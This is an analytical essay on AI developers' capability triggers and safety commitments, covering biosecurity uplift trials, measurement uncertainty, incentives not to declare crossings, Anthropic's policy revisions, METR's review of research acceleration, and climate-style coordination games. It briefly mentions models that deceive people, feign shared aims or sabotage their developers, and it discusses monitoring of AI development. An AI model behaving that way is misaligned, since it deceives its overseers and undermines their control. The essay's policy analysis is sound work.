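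These results bear on p, the chance of success that a model's full help would add for each would-be attacker. A standard calculation from the main result gives a range from about minus 10 to plus 7 percentage points. The top of that range is below the 10 percent that Karnofsky offered as an example of a substantial chance, but the two percentages aren't really comparable, so this doesn't show that the models of mid-2025 were below his trigger. Karnofsky's imagined attacker has six months to build and release a real weapon. The trial's participants had eight weeks to do separate tasks, and they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Some of these differences make the trial easier than a real attack, and others make it harder.

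In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models outperformed both experts and novices with only the internet on biosecurity-related tasks done on a computer. A developer could not call the risk low if it relied on this study, but would struggle to call it high if it relied on the laboratory trial.

Anthropic wrote that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" with ambiguous results, and it probably meant this one. Hong and colleagues thank four Anthropic employees for helping to design and run the study. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic co-founded, helped pay for it, and the Forum's *Latest from the FMF* calls it one of the most comprehensive of its kind. However, six days after the date on the published paper, Karnofsky described the results of Anthropic's trial as forthcoming, and neither document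 names the other, so he may have had a different study in mind.

If it was the same trial, it shows how slowly such evidence arrives. Participants could use Opus 4, the model Anthropic had been unsure about in May 2025. The paper appeared in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Opus 4.6. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary of the trial it ran, calls the study a snapshot of mid-2025 capabilities.

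An inconclusive trial can still narrow a disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters who saw the results and one another's predictions moved noticeably closer together on the risk of an outbreak. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from models, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. So even a clear laboratory result would leave open how much a given benefit adds to the risk.

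### How wide the zone is

A simple calculation shows how long developers might stay in the grey zone. Suppose that a test estimates a model's capability with a standard error equal to half a year of progress, so that about two thirds of the time the estimate is within half a year of the truth. Suppose also that the errors follow a bell curve and that the developer has no other evidence. The developer will be 5 percent confident that a model has passed the trigger when the estimate is 1.645 standard errors below it, and 95 percent confident when the estimate is the same distance above. The time between these two points is

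2 × 1.645 × 0.5 = about 1.6 years

The next table gives this time, in years, for tests of different quality and for different demands on the evidence.

| Standard error of the test | From 10% to 90% confidence | From 5% to 95% | From 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months of progress | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 6 months of progress | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 12 months of progress | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.7 |

A developer that releases a major model every four months would release about five during those 1.6 years. Each might be past the trigger, but for most of them the developer could not say so with much confidence. If progress doubled in speed while the tests stayed equally crude, the developer would cross the same range of capability in half the time.

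More tests help only if their errors differ. Averaging four independent tests would halve the standard error and therefore the width of the zone. But four written biology exams could all fail to measure the same thing, such as whether a novice can keep cells alive with a model's help, and averaging their scores would not correct the omission.

Anthropic had spent nine months in the zone for weapons advice by February 2026 and had not yet left it, so nine months is a minimum. OpenAI got through the zone so quickly with Astra partly because it could test the dangerous ability directly. An attack on a browser either works or doesn't, and testers can safely try one on their own machines within hours. For biological weapons, even the test with a harmless substitute took a summer, so the zone is likely to stay widest there.

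### How much doubt is enough

"Cannot rule out" has to mean more than a nonzero chance that the model is past the trigger. With a standard error of half a year, a model that tests two years below the trigger still has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being past it, and no developer would act on that. The chance that justifies the safeguards lies somewhere between that figure and near certainty.

The cost of the safeguards and the shape of the risk determine where that point should be. Package A from the earlier example costs 40 million dollars a year and halves the expected loss. Suppose the trigger is correctly set at the capability where A starts to save more than it costs, and the test has a standard error of half a year. The developer should adopt A once its average saving across the capabilities the model might have equals its cost.

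| How the loss grows with capability | Chance of having passed the trigger at which to act |
|---|---|
| Doubles with each year of progress | about 43% |
| Grows tenfold with each year of progress | about 28% |
| Doubles, and also jumps by a billion dollars a year at the trigger | about 3.5% |

On the gentle curve, a model just past the trigger is hardly more dangerous than one just below it, so the developer can wait until the probability that the model is past the trigger is nearly 50 percent. If it acted at 5 percent instead, it would adopt A almost nine months too early, at a net cost of about 6 million dollars. If danger jumps at the trigger, the developer should act even when the probability is small, because wrongly treating the model as below the trigger would cause a much larger loss.

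A developer can sensibly follow a strict rule-out standard even if the danger rises smoothly. A critic could take such a standard as evidence for the objection to tiers, since acting on slight doubt makes most sense where the danger jumps, and a developer that does so seems to believe in a jump. But slight doubt can also be enough reason to act on a smooth curve if the trigger is too high. Suppose that the loss rises smoothly, and that the developer has set its trigger one year of progress above the point where A becomes worthwhile. It should then act when the chance of having passed the trigger is only about 1.5 percent. Giving extra weight to catastrophic losses also lowers the chance at which it should act, so a strict standard is especially sensible if the trigger describes something as bad as significant help with a weapon of mass destruction.

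The rule-out standard has protected people without anyone having to show that danger comes in steps. Opus 4 had its classifiers from release, and they would have been equally useful whether the risk from weapons advice rises suddenly or gradually. But the safeguards still come on all at once, when the developer decides that it has enough doubt. If risk rises smoothly, the misallocation complaint applies on a small scale here, since Opus 4 got all of these safeguards and the slightly weaker Sonnet 4 got none. This difference in treatment is easier to defend if the gap between the models was as large as Anthropic reported.

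The trigger has also become a range, and the question is now where in that range a developer should act. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of these decisions give no probability. "Sufficiently far below" and "cannot rule out" could describe a 1 percent chance that a model has passed the trigger or a 30 percent chance, so two developers with identical triggers could use these words and act at different times. If the estimated date of passing the trigger has a standard error of half a year, a developer that acts at 1 percent would switch its safeguards on about eleven months before one that acts at 30 percent. A developer could be clearer by asking its testers and some outside forecasters for the chance that a model has passed the trigger, and publishing the figure above which it will act. Their estimates would be rough, but readers could see whether the company had kept to its own rule.

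## What fixed lines do to those who must apply them

A developer that publishes the level of doubt at which it will act gives up some freedom, and may regret this once it has a profitable model ready to release. It has a good reason to accept this limit even if danger rises smoothly, because a developer that judges each small increase in risk separately can accept every one and still end up with a total it would have refused at the outset. But if crossing a line has heavy consequences, the developer also has a reason not to find that a model has crossed it.

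### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn described the first problem in "The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (1990). A man agrees to wear a medical device that sends an electric current through his body day and night. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may try out different settings before choosing to stay where he was or move up by one. Each move up earns him 10,000 dollars, but he can never permanently turn the dial back down.

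In the first week he compares 0 with 1, feels no difference and takes the money. The same reasoning applies to 1 and 2, and to every later pair. But the high settings are agony. By the time he reaches 1,000 he has 10 million dollars and would gladly give it all back to return to 0. At every setting before the top he prefers the next one to the one he has, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000.

Quinn thinks the man should choose a stopping point before he starts, by comparing settings far enough apart to feel different, such as 0, 100 and 200. Suppose he decides that 150 gives him the best mix of money and discomfort. When he gets there, 151 will look slightly better, but Quinn thinks he should keep to his plan because nothing has happened that he didn't foresee. Nothing distinguishes 150 from 149 or 151. He needs a definite stopping point only because each next setting will look slightly better, and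 without one he would keep going to the highest setting.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman gave a different answer in "Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (2012). The man wants money, but he also wants a life without too much pain. They call the second aim a vague project, because it does not succeed or fail at any particular moment. No single turn of the dial will ruin it, but he will fail if he always moves up, so he has to stop somewhere. He can reasonably stop at any of many settings, even though one more step would have done no harm. On this account, a man with good judgement could stop within the acceptable range without planning ahead, though a plan is useful if he doubts that he will.

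AI developers differ from Quinn's man in that each gain in a dangerous capability presumably adds some risk, whether or not anyone notices. A developer that could measure risk exactly would therefore stop at its decision threshold. With real tests, though, it is in much the same position as he is. Suppose again that a test's standard error is half a year of progress, that the developer releases a major model every four months, and that risk doubles every year. Each model then carries 26 percent more risk than the last. If the errors are independent and the developer wants no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it will detect the increase only about 12 percent of the time when it compares a model with the previous one. If it compares the model with one from two years earlier, when the risk was a quarter as high, it will detect the increase about 88 percent of the time.

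A developer that asks whether each model is clearly more dangerous than the last will therefore usually answer no, even as the risk grows eightfold in three years. A fixed line makes the developer compare each model with a distant threshold instead of with the previous model.

Chris Painter, the director of METR, raised a similar worry in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that he told TIME he liked the new policy's emphasis on openness but feared that its flexibility could lead to a "frog-boiling" effect. In the story, a frog stays in slowly heated water because at no moment does the heat alarm it. Engadget explains the effect as a never-ending series of rationalizations, which also describes Quinn's man, who has a good reason for every step. Painter's warning is about gradual danger, and this argument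 for fixed lines is strongest when danger rises smoothly, which is where the critics of tiers say that lines make no sense.

### The pressure not to find a crossing

The self-torturer can at least read his dial, whereas an AI developer has to work out its own reading from ambiguous tests and may lose a great deal if that reading is high.

Karnofsky has described feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the capabilities that would trigger stronger protections and that its safeguards were on track. Under the old policy, people generally understood the next triggers for weapons and AI research to require protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those triggers within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, potentially for years,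 or slowing it almost as much. Declaring that a model had reached one of the triggers could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company", and he thought it would have brought the public little benefit. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

He led the rewrite that removed these requirements, so he had a reason to describe them as harmful. But his account is also awkward for his employer, which makes the pressure he describes more believable. His assurance about the calls is weaker evidence, because people under pressure can favour the convenient reading of an unclear result without noticing. Each of their judgements may look reasonable on its own.

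GovAI lists the same incentive among Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite and adds that it could give the public a misleading picture of the risk. GovAI thinks the old escape clause would not have removed the problem. If Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and then invoked the clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that it was adding only a little risk "even when it wasn't". GovAI largely accepts Anthropic's justification but still thinks dropping the promise makes the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely.

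Two of Anthropic's decisions fit Karnofsky's description. It treated Claude Opus 4 as a precautionary case when the safeguards were ready, but judged Claude Opus 4.6 below the higher weapons trigger when crossing it would have required protections Anthropic did not have. The contrast is only suggestive, because the expert trial of Opus 4.6 was also somewhat reassuring. OpenAI's finding on Astra is a partial counterexample. The Critical level carries the heaviest requirements in OpenAI's framework, but the company had already spent weeks on safeguards.

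Some observers never expected Anthropic's safety commitments to force it to pause. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recounts that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, had predicted a substantial chance that they would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, set up a prediction market on this, and by April 2026 its estimate was near zero. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" but still thinks people should hold Anthropic to account for abandoning it. Mowshowitz regrets the loss more, and thinks it was very good for safety that Anthropic had treated its commitments as something it could not break lightly.

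### Clustering below a cut-off

Economists have studied the same incentive in tax systems. Suppose people who earn up to 50,000 dollars pay 10 percent of their income, and people who earn more pay 12 percent of all of it. Someone who earns 50,000 keeps 45,000, but someone who earns 51,000 keeps only 44,880. Nobody gains by earning between 50,000 and about 51,136 dollars, so people near the cut-off have a reason to stay below it. Economists call such a cut-off a notch. If the higher rate applied only to income above 50,000, people who earned more would always keep more, and the incentive to stay below would be much weaker.

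Henrik Kleven's review "Bunching" (2016) found that taxpayers cluster below notches, but many don't respond even when they would clearly gain, perhaps because they can't easily change their income or don't know the rules. Who reports the income also matters. Emmanuel Saez found in 2010 that self-employed Americans clustered at one cut-off in a tax credit for low earners, while wage earners did not. Employers report wages to the tax authority, whereas self-employed people mostly report their own income.

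An AI trigger is a notch, because crossing it brings all the safeguards into force at once. A developer can stay below it by training a slightly weaker model or by testing the model less thoroughly, but only the first limits the risk. A compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations creates a similar incentive, and if developers responded to it, models would cluster just below that figure. To detect a cluster, researchers would need reliable figures for many models, but developers seldom publish their training compute, and outside estimates are often too rough to distinguish 0.9 × 10²⁵ from 1.1 × 10²⁵. Leading developers may also have little reason to stay below the threshold, since a frontier model needs far more compute, but a smaller company near it would have more to gain.

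Capability triggers have no common scale on which clustering could show up. Unlike a taxpayer, a developer under pressure can also move the cut-off.

### How Anthropic's lines moved

Quinn's man has a good reason to change his plan if he learns something unforeseen, but not if he merely finds the next step tempting. Similarly, a change to a fixed line looks like a correction if it rests on something the developer has learned, and like an escape if the old line was about to become hard to keep and the argument for moving it would have been just as good years before.

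In October 2024, Anthropic demoted its autonomous replication trigger to a checkpoint. This was probably a correction, since Anthropic had changed its mind about the threat and added a trigger for AI research in the same revision. But the safeguards the old trigger required would not be ready for another seven months, so Anthropic would have had to pause if a model had reached it.

A less prominent change in May 2025 looks more like an escape from a commitment. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic decided that its new security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who might steal the weights. It argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of users, who were more likely to get past the model's refusals than to obtain stolen weights. That may well be right, but the argument did not depend on any new discovery. Karnofsky says that stopping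 such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic's requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient" fits this case.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the trigger for models that could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. According to GovAI, a single trigger replaced the two earlier ones for AI research. It kept the definition of the higher one, which was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic also stopped promising a written case, at the lower level, that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

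This is the clearest example of a company relaxing a trigger that had begun to constrain it. In the same month, Anthropic had struggled to rule out that Opus 4.6 met the trigger. The change saved the company little work at first, because it was already doing both things the trigger required. But it lost an early warning, and by July it suggested in its own policy that earlier triggers might be sensible.

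Anthropic revised the remaining research trigger on 2 April, five weeks after introducing it, and called the revision mostly a clarification, with some changes of substance to match its original intent. It revised the trigger again on 8 July. To meet it, progress must now run at twice the pace expected without much help from AI, and also at twice the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic decided that the trigger would not be met if, for example, a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress and AI tools doubled it again. AI would have doubled the speed of research in that case, but progress would be no faster than before.

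The July change made the trigger harder to reach, but there was a good argument for it. The trigger is supposed to detect AI progress that feeds on itself, and if a slowdown elsewhere keeps cancelling the gains from AI, progress may continue at its old pace. The timing was awkward, though. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the outside tester METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July, one week after the revision, posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the line.

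Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied 1.97. METR also thought the public version understated the acceleration. Tax economists look for reported figures that cluster just below a threshold, but a single figure cannot show clustering. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the line had not yet been crossed in July.

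### A crossing that Anthropic did declare

On 10 November 2026, as Zinner recounts, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned stock market listing to tell investors that it had met the trigger. It based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because the trigger covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes.

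This counts against the idea that Anthropic kept rewriting the trigger so that it would never have to declare a crossing. It also fits Karnofsky's theory that people report more honestly when less depends on the answer. By November, the trigger called for ambitious security research, comprehensive monitoring of AI development inside the company, and further alignment tests, instead of the general pause it had once called for. But other things had changed too. A company that leaves important facts out of a prospectus can face lawsuits from investors, and METR had published its findings five days before. Any of these could have prompted the declaration.

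Some consequences may also not have taken effect. The requirement for an external review of a heavily redacted report and the promise to delay development if Anthropic has a clear lead both depend on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research trigger. The day before the filing, the company wrote that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the trigger, though it was uncertain. The filing does not name the future models it refers to. Treating the trigger as crossed because of expected models could therefore leave the requirements that depend on a particular model unused for some time.

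The prospectus also contains the best evidence for Painter's worry. In the first version, in October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later, the company added that this had already happened.

### Lines that nobody drew

A proposal for "retroactive if-then commitments" would guard against gradual acceptance in another way, by having developers act as if they had written their promises several years ago. Someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. According to the proposal, models have since done such things, or come close, so developers should pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and developers have put them in place.

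The idea resembles the self-torturer's comparison with a distant setting, and it is a useful exercise for anyone who suspects their standards have slipped. A serious weakness of using it as a rule is that nobody wrote these commitments, so whoever applies the rule decides what people in 2020 would have promised. Early lines can also be wrong, as Anthropic's experience with autonomous replication suggests.

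A developer could get much of the benefit from lines it actually drew if it kept testing new models against each trigger it retired and published the results. Anthropic, for example, could report whether its latest models can do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. This would show readers how far the models had gone past the point that once worried the company, without binding it to a bad line.

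### Which lines are easier to keep

A simple calculation shows how the design of a line affects a developer's willingness to declare a crossing. Suppose that declaring one costs the developer D, whether or not the model has really crossed. If the developer stays silent about a real crossing, outsiders discover it with probability q, and the developer then loses F in fines, lawsuits and reputation. If x is the chance that the model has crossed, a purely self-interested developer will declare a crossing when

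x × q × F > D

The table assumes that F is 2 billion dollars. It gives the lowest chance of a crossing at which this developer would speak up.

| Cost of declaring a crossing | Outsiders discover 1 in 10 hidden crossings | Outsiders discover 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards costing 40 million dollars | 20% | 4% |
| A pause costing 600 million dollars | Never | 60% |

Real developers also care about the people a model might harm, so they should do better than this. But the table shows how a company that intends to act whenever it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a line could drift towards demanding near proof when acting would mean a pause.

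Outside checks help only if the line is measurable and the checkers can show their evidence. The research trigger does poorly on both counts. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A trigger at 2 is well inside that range. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 percent of the overall speed-up. METR's own staff disagreed about what this meant for the trigger. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the study, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed it.

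Readers can't easily settle the matter for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details could have helped other developers go faster. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but the secrecy makes a trigger based on the pace of research hard for outsiders to police. They could more easily check a trigger based on a task that independent testers can run themselves.

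Publishing a line helps in a different way. It did not stop Anthropic from moving its lines, but it made each move visible and gave the company a reason to explain itself. Critics can argue about the revisions only because Anthropic published a change log.

If outsiders set the line, a developer would find it harder to escape, but a bad line would also be harder to correct. If a regulator had written the autonomous replication trigger into law, removing it might have taken years. The evidence from taxes suggests that who does the measuring matters more than who sets the line. A developer could propose changes to its own triggers, while an outside body runs the tests and decides whether a change may take effect before the next model's release.

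The consequences of crossing a line should be moderate, but they still have to protect people. Karnofsky credits the first weapons trigger with pushing Anthropic to make its models much harder to misuse than they would otherwise have been, and thinks such pressure works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. A developer can keep each demand achievable by setting several triggers and adding a few safeguards at each, just as a tax that rises in small steps gives people less reason to stay below any one step. This works well if danger rises gradually, because no single point requires all the safeguards at once. If danger jumps, most of the safeguards have to be in place at one point, and the developer is under the most pressure not to find that a model has crossed the line exactly where missing it would do the most harm.

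## Whether fixed triggers help coordination when risk is smooth

An AI developer that keeps to its own triggers pays for safeguards that protect everyone, including rivals that pay for none. Even a conscientious company will struggle to keep this up if the others don't join in. Supporters of if-then commitments hoped that named triggers would also help with this problem, by giving developers and governments a shared point at which to act. It is easier to see how this could work if danger jumps at a known level of capability than if it rises smoothly, because with a smooth rise the trigger differs from nearby levels mainly in having been named.

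### A game with a step and a game without one

Suppose that two developers will each lose 10 unless both pay 4 for safeguards. A developer that expects the other to pay will also pay, since it then loses 4 instead of 10. If it expects the other not to pay, it will keep its money, since paying would raise its loss from 10 to 14. Both are better off if both pay, and each should pay if it thinks the other is at least 40 percent likely to. A public promise can probably create that much confidence.

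Without the step, a developer gives up 4 to adopt safeguards, and they bring each of the two developers a benefit of 3, whether or not the other adopts them too. Adopting them leaves a developer 1 worse off, so neither does, although each would gain 2 if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows what a developer gains or loses in each game.

| | Danger step: it pays | Danger step: it doesn't | Smooth risk: it pays | Smooth risk: it doesn't |
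|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other pays | −4 | −10 | +2 | +3 |
| The other doesn't | −14 | −10 | −1 | 0 |

Naming a trigger changes none of these numbers. It still works in the first game, because the developers only need to know when to adopt safeguards. In the second, each developer would do better by leaving the safeguards to the other, even if both had agreed in writing that it was time to adopt them.

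In the second game, one developer's safeguards do some good even if the other has none. That seems right for models that might sabotage their own developer, since each unprotected model is a separate danger. It fits weapons advice less well, because an attacker who can choose between two equally capable models will use the one with weaker safeguards. If safeguards help only when both developers have them, and are then worth 6 to each, a developer that adds them alone loses 4, while each gains 2 if both add them. This is a coordination game like the first one, even if the danger rises smoothly with capability.

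Such an agreement is fragile, though, because each developer needs to be at least two-thirds sure that all the others will join. If there are eight developers with the same costs and benefits, and they decide independently, each must think every other developer is about 94 percent likely to join. One developer that gives its model away without safeguards can undo the benefit for everyone.

### What a trigger adds when developers meet again

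Real developers face the same choice year after year, so each can make its own behaviour depend on what the other did before. Suppose that each pays as long as the other has paid, and stops for good if the other ever fails to. Let next year's payoff count for w times as much as this year's. In the game without a step, keeping the deal is worth 2 + 2w + 2w² and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − w). Breaking it is worth 3 this year and nothing afterwards. The deal holds if

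2 / (1 − w) ≥ 3

which means that w must be at least a third. Most companies care about next year more than that. But a developer that expects the race to be over in a year or two, or that may run out of money first, might not.

This calculation does not include a trigger. But in practice, nobody can keep or break an agreement to act "when the risk is high enough", because each side can always say that the risk is not high enough yet. The parties need to agree on a point at which to start, and many different points would work.

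The economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960. He asked people where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them said noon. The booth was no better than many other places, but each person could expect the other to think of it. A solution people choose for this reason is called a focal point.

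Schelling also applied the idea to war. A small nuclear weapon can do less damage than a large conventional raid, so there is no jump in destruction where conventional weapons end and nuclear ones begin. He thought the distinction still restrained governments because all sides can recognize "no nuclear weapons" as a limit, whereas "only a few small ones" would lead to endless arguments about how few and how small.

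Fixed triggers are more useful for coordination when risk rises smoothly, because no point on the curve stands out as the time to act and developers have to pick one themselves. If danger jumps at a known point, they can use the jump as the signal to act.

A trigger can also make a breach visible. A developer can't infer the other's breach from its own results, because the breach only slightly raises the chance of a rare disaster. If it has a probability q of noticing the breach each year, the deal holds only if w is at least 1/(1 + 2q).

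| Chance per year of noticing a breach | Least weight that next year's payoff must have |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 10% | 83% |

False alarms also undermine coordination, because a developer that wrongly believes the other has cheated will stop keeping its own commitment. A vague trigger makes both false alarms and missed cheating more likely.

### The years in which a shared trigger matters

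The same reasoning extends to N developers. Let each one's safeguards cost K and be worth v to every developer. If v is below K/N, the safeguards are not worth their cost even when everyone benefits. If v is above K, each developer will buy them for its own sake. A shared trigger can matter only in between, while

K/N < v < K

With eight developers and a value v that doubles every year, this period lasts three years, because v has to double three times to grow eightfold. With two developers, it lasts one year. If v grew tenfold every year, the period would last about eleven months for eight developers. So cooperation can help most when many developers are at the frontier and the danger rises slowly enough to give them time to organize.

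The trigger doesn't have to be in exactly the right place, and an arbitrary one that every developer accepts is worth much more than an ideal one that only some accept. Suppose there are eight developers, and safeguards cost each of them 4 a year. If all eight start at the best moment, when v reaches 0.5, each gains about 28 over the three years compared with nobody paying until v reaches 4. Starting a year early reduces this gain by about 1.1, a year late by about 1.8, and two years late by about 9.3. If they spend the three years arguing about when to start, they lose all 28.

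A developer may cheat in the last of the three years, when it has little to fear from retaliation because everyone will soon be buying the safeguards anyway. If the others foresee this, they have a reason to cheat a year earlier, and by the same reasoning the deal never begins. But this argument depends on everyone knowing when the period ends, and nobody does. A series of triggers weakens it further. A second set of safeguards, which costs 32 and gives the same benefit, becomes worth buying jointly just as the first becomes worth buying alone, so a developer that cheats on the first deal risks losing the next one.

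### Experiments with known and uncertain thresholds

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg have tested both kinds of game with students in Germany, using money to represent the climate. They reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) that fear of a dangerous threshold can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Barrett set out the theory in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), writing that "nature herself enforces an agreement" if countries know where the threshold is and have enough to lose by crossing it.

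The students played in groups of ten. Each could give the group up to ten cheap chips, costing 10 cents each, and ten expensive chips, costing 1 euro each. Each chip given paid 5 cents to all ten players, so a cheap chip cost its giver more than it returned but was worth 50 cents to the group. In most versions, each player also lost 15 euros if the group gave fewer chips than a threshold, which was either exactly 150 or an unknown number within a range centred on 150. The players first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding. Then they all chose what to give, at the same time and only once.

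Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the width of the range in which the threshold could fall. They had predicted that behaviour would change sharply at a width of about 16 chips. Within the range, each additional chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 divided by the width. With a width of 10, an expensive chip therefore saves its giver 1.50 euros on average and is worth buying. With a width of 20, it saves only 75 cents and isn't worth buying, even with the 5 cents that every chip returns.

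A second paper, *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (2014), added a version with no threshold. Each row of the table covers ten groups.

| Threshold for catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| Between 145 and 155 | 80% | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance |
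| Between 140 and 160 | 55% | None |
| Between 135 and 165 | 46% | None |
| Between 100 and 200 | 18% | None for certain; 1 had a 7% chance |
| No threshold | 33% | Not applicable |

These results suggest that tiers would not be easy to justify even if danger came in steps. A danger step helped the players cooperate when they knew almost exactly where it was, but when they knew only that it was between 140 and 160, every group went over it. Barrett told Climate Central, a climate news organization, that uncertainty about the threshold would have to fall nearly to zero to change countries' incentives, and that in reality it never will. AI developers would have the same trouble, because if automated research becomes self-sustaining at some level of capability, nobody can say what that level is. For at least nine months, Anthropic could not tell whether its models had passed its trigger for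 weapons advice, even though it had defined that trigger itself.

The version without a threshold is the closest match to a named target on a smooth risk. A cheap chip was worth between a tenth of its cost and its full cost to each player, so giving one was a net gain for the group but a net loss for the giver. Expensive chips were not worth buying even for the group. The best target was therefore 100, all the cheap chips and none of the expensive ones. Sixty-three percent of players proposed exactly 100, and 65 percent pledged the 10 chips each that would achieve it. The groups then gave 49 chips on average, and 42 percent of the players gave none. What players pledged did not correlate with what they gave.

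These players found a focal point easily and then ignored it. The questionnaire answers fit the theory. When the threshold was exactly 150, most players said they made their pledges to show what they intended to give. Without a threshold, the most common reason was to get others to give more. Only 8 percent of players without a threshold strongly trusted the others to keep their pledges, compared with 47 percent of those with a known threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg note that in earlier research, this kind of limited, anonymous communication helped people coordinate but was much less reliable at getting them to cooperate against their own interests.

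Still, 49 chips is well above the zero expected from self-interested players. The shared target and the low price of the chips could each explain some of the difference, but the experiment can't separate their effects because every group made proposals and pledges. Groups facing the widest uncertain range gave more, 77 chips on average. Barrett and Dannenberg infer that talk of "dangerous" climate change has probably led countries to cut emissions somewhat further than talk of gradual change would have. A developer could exploit this effect by describing its trigger as the point where danger suddenly jumps, but that would mislead people if the risk is smooth.

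None of these versions tests the best case for triggers, in which the parties agree on one artificial line, play for many rounds, and can each see who has kept to it. The students played once for real, were identified by letters instead of names, and never had to settle on a single target. *Bargaining in Climate Change Negotiations* (2018), which reports a different experiment on sharing the cost of emissions cuts, notes that laboratory work on dangerous climate change had until then focused on games with a real threshold.

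The nearest evidence on repeated play comes from Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's "Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments" (2000). The games had no point at which danger suddenly rose. When the same people played together for ten rounds, contributions fell over time, but when they could pay to fine one another after each round, contributions rose almost to the maximum. This suggests that a trigger will help mainly where the parties can punish a breach, though the experiment included no triggers.

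### The two-degree target

Governments have tried something like the missing experiment. In the 2009 Copenhagen Accord they recognized "the scientific view" that warming should stay below two degrees Celsius, and in the 2015 Paris Agreement nearly all of them adopted a limit "well below" two degrees. Most damage from warming increases gradually. Some parts of the climate may have tipping points, but scientists can't locate them precisely, and none is known to be at two degrees.

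Carlo Jaeger and Julia Jaeger defended the two-degree target in "Three Views of Two Degrees" (2011). They traced it to a marginal remark in an early paper on climate policy and described three ways to understand it: as the edge of catastrophe, as the point where the costs and benefits of cutting emissions balance, or as a focal point for countries that need to coordinate. They thought the last view was the best. On that view, governments can treat the number as useful without claiming that science discovered it, and they can choose a new one as they learn more. A temporary overshoot is also no reason to panic or give up.

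In "A Scientific Critique of the Two-Degree Climate Change Target" (2016), the climate scientist Reto Knutti and three colleagues wrote that the public believes scientists identified two degrees as a safe limit, but that no scientific assessment ever did. They accepted that the number was useful for anchoring discussion. Their more damaging criticism was that it had not produced the necessary emissions cuts. They urged governments to agree on how to start cutting emissions instead of on where to end, because the decisions needed now are much the same for a limit of 1.5 degrees as for 2.

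Both sides have been partly right. The target provided a common measure, so analysts can add up national pledges and publish the shortfall. A Dutch court also relied on it in 2015 when ordering the government to cut emissions faster, and the country's supreme court upheld the order in 2019. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8 degrees of warming this century, down from between 3 and 3.5 degrees when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Some of that drop is due to cheap solar panels and batteries, however, and global emissions were still higher in 2024 than in 2015.

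The climate target sets a limit for the whole world but assigns no task to any country, so a country can support it sincerely and leave the work to others. An if-then commitment can avoid this weakness by naming who must do what, and when, which is closer to the agreement on how to start that Knutti and his colleagues wanted. But the climate target is easier to measure, because scientists in rival countries can take the temperature and get nearly the same answer. Nobody can do that for the help a model gives to a novice who wants to cause harm.

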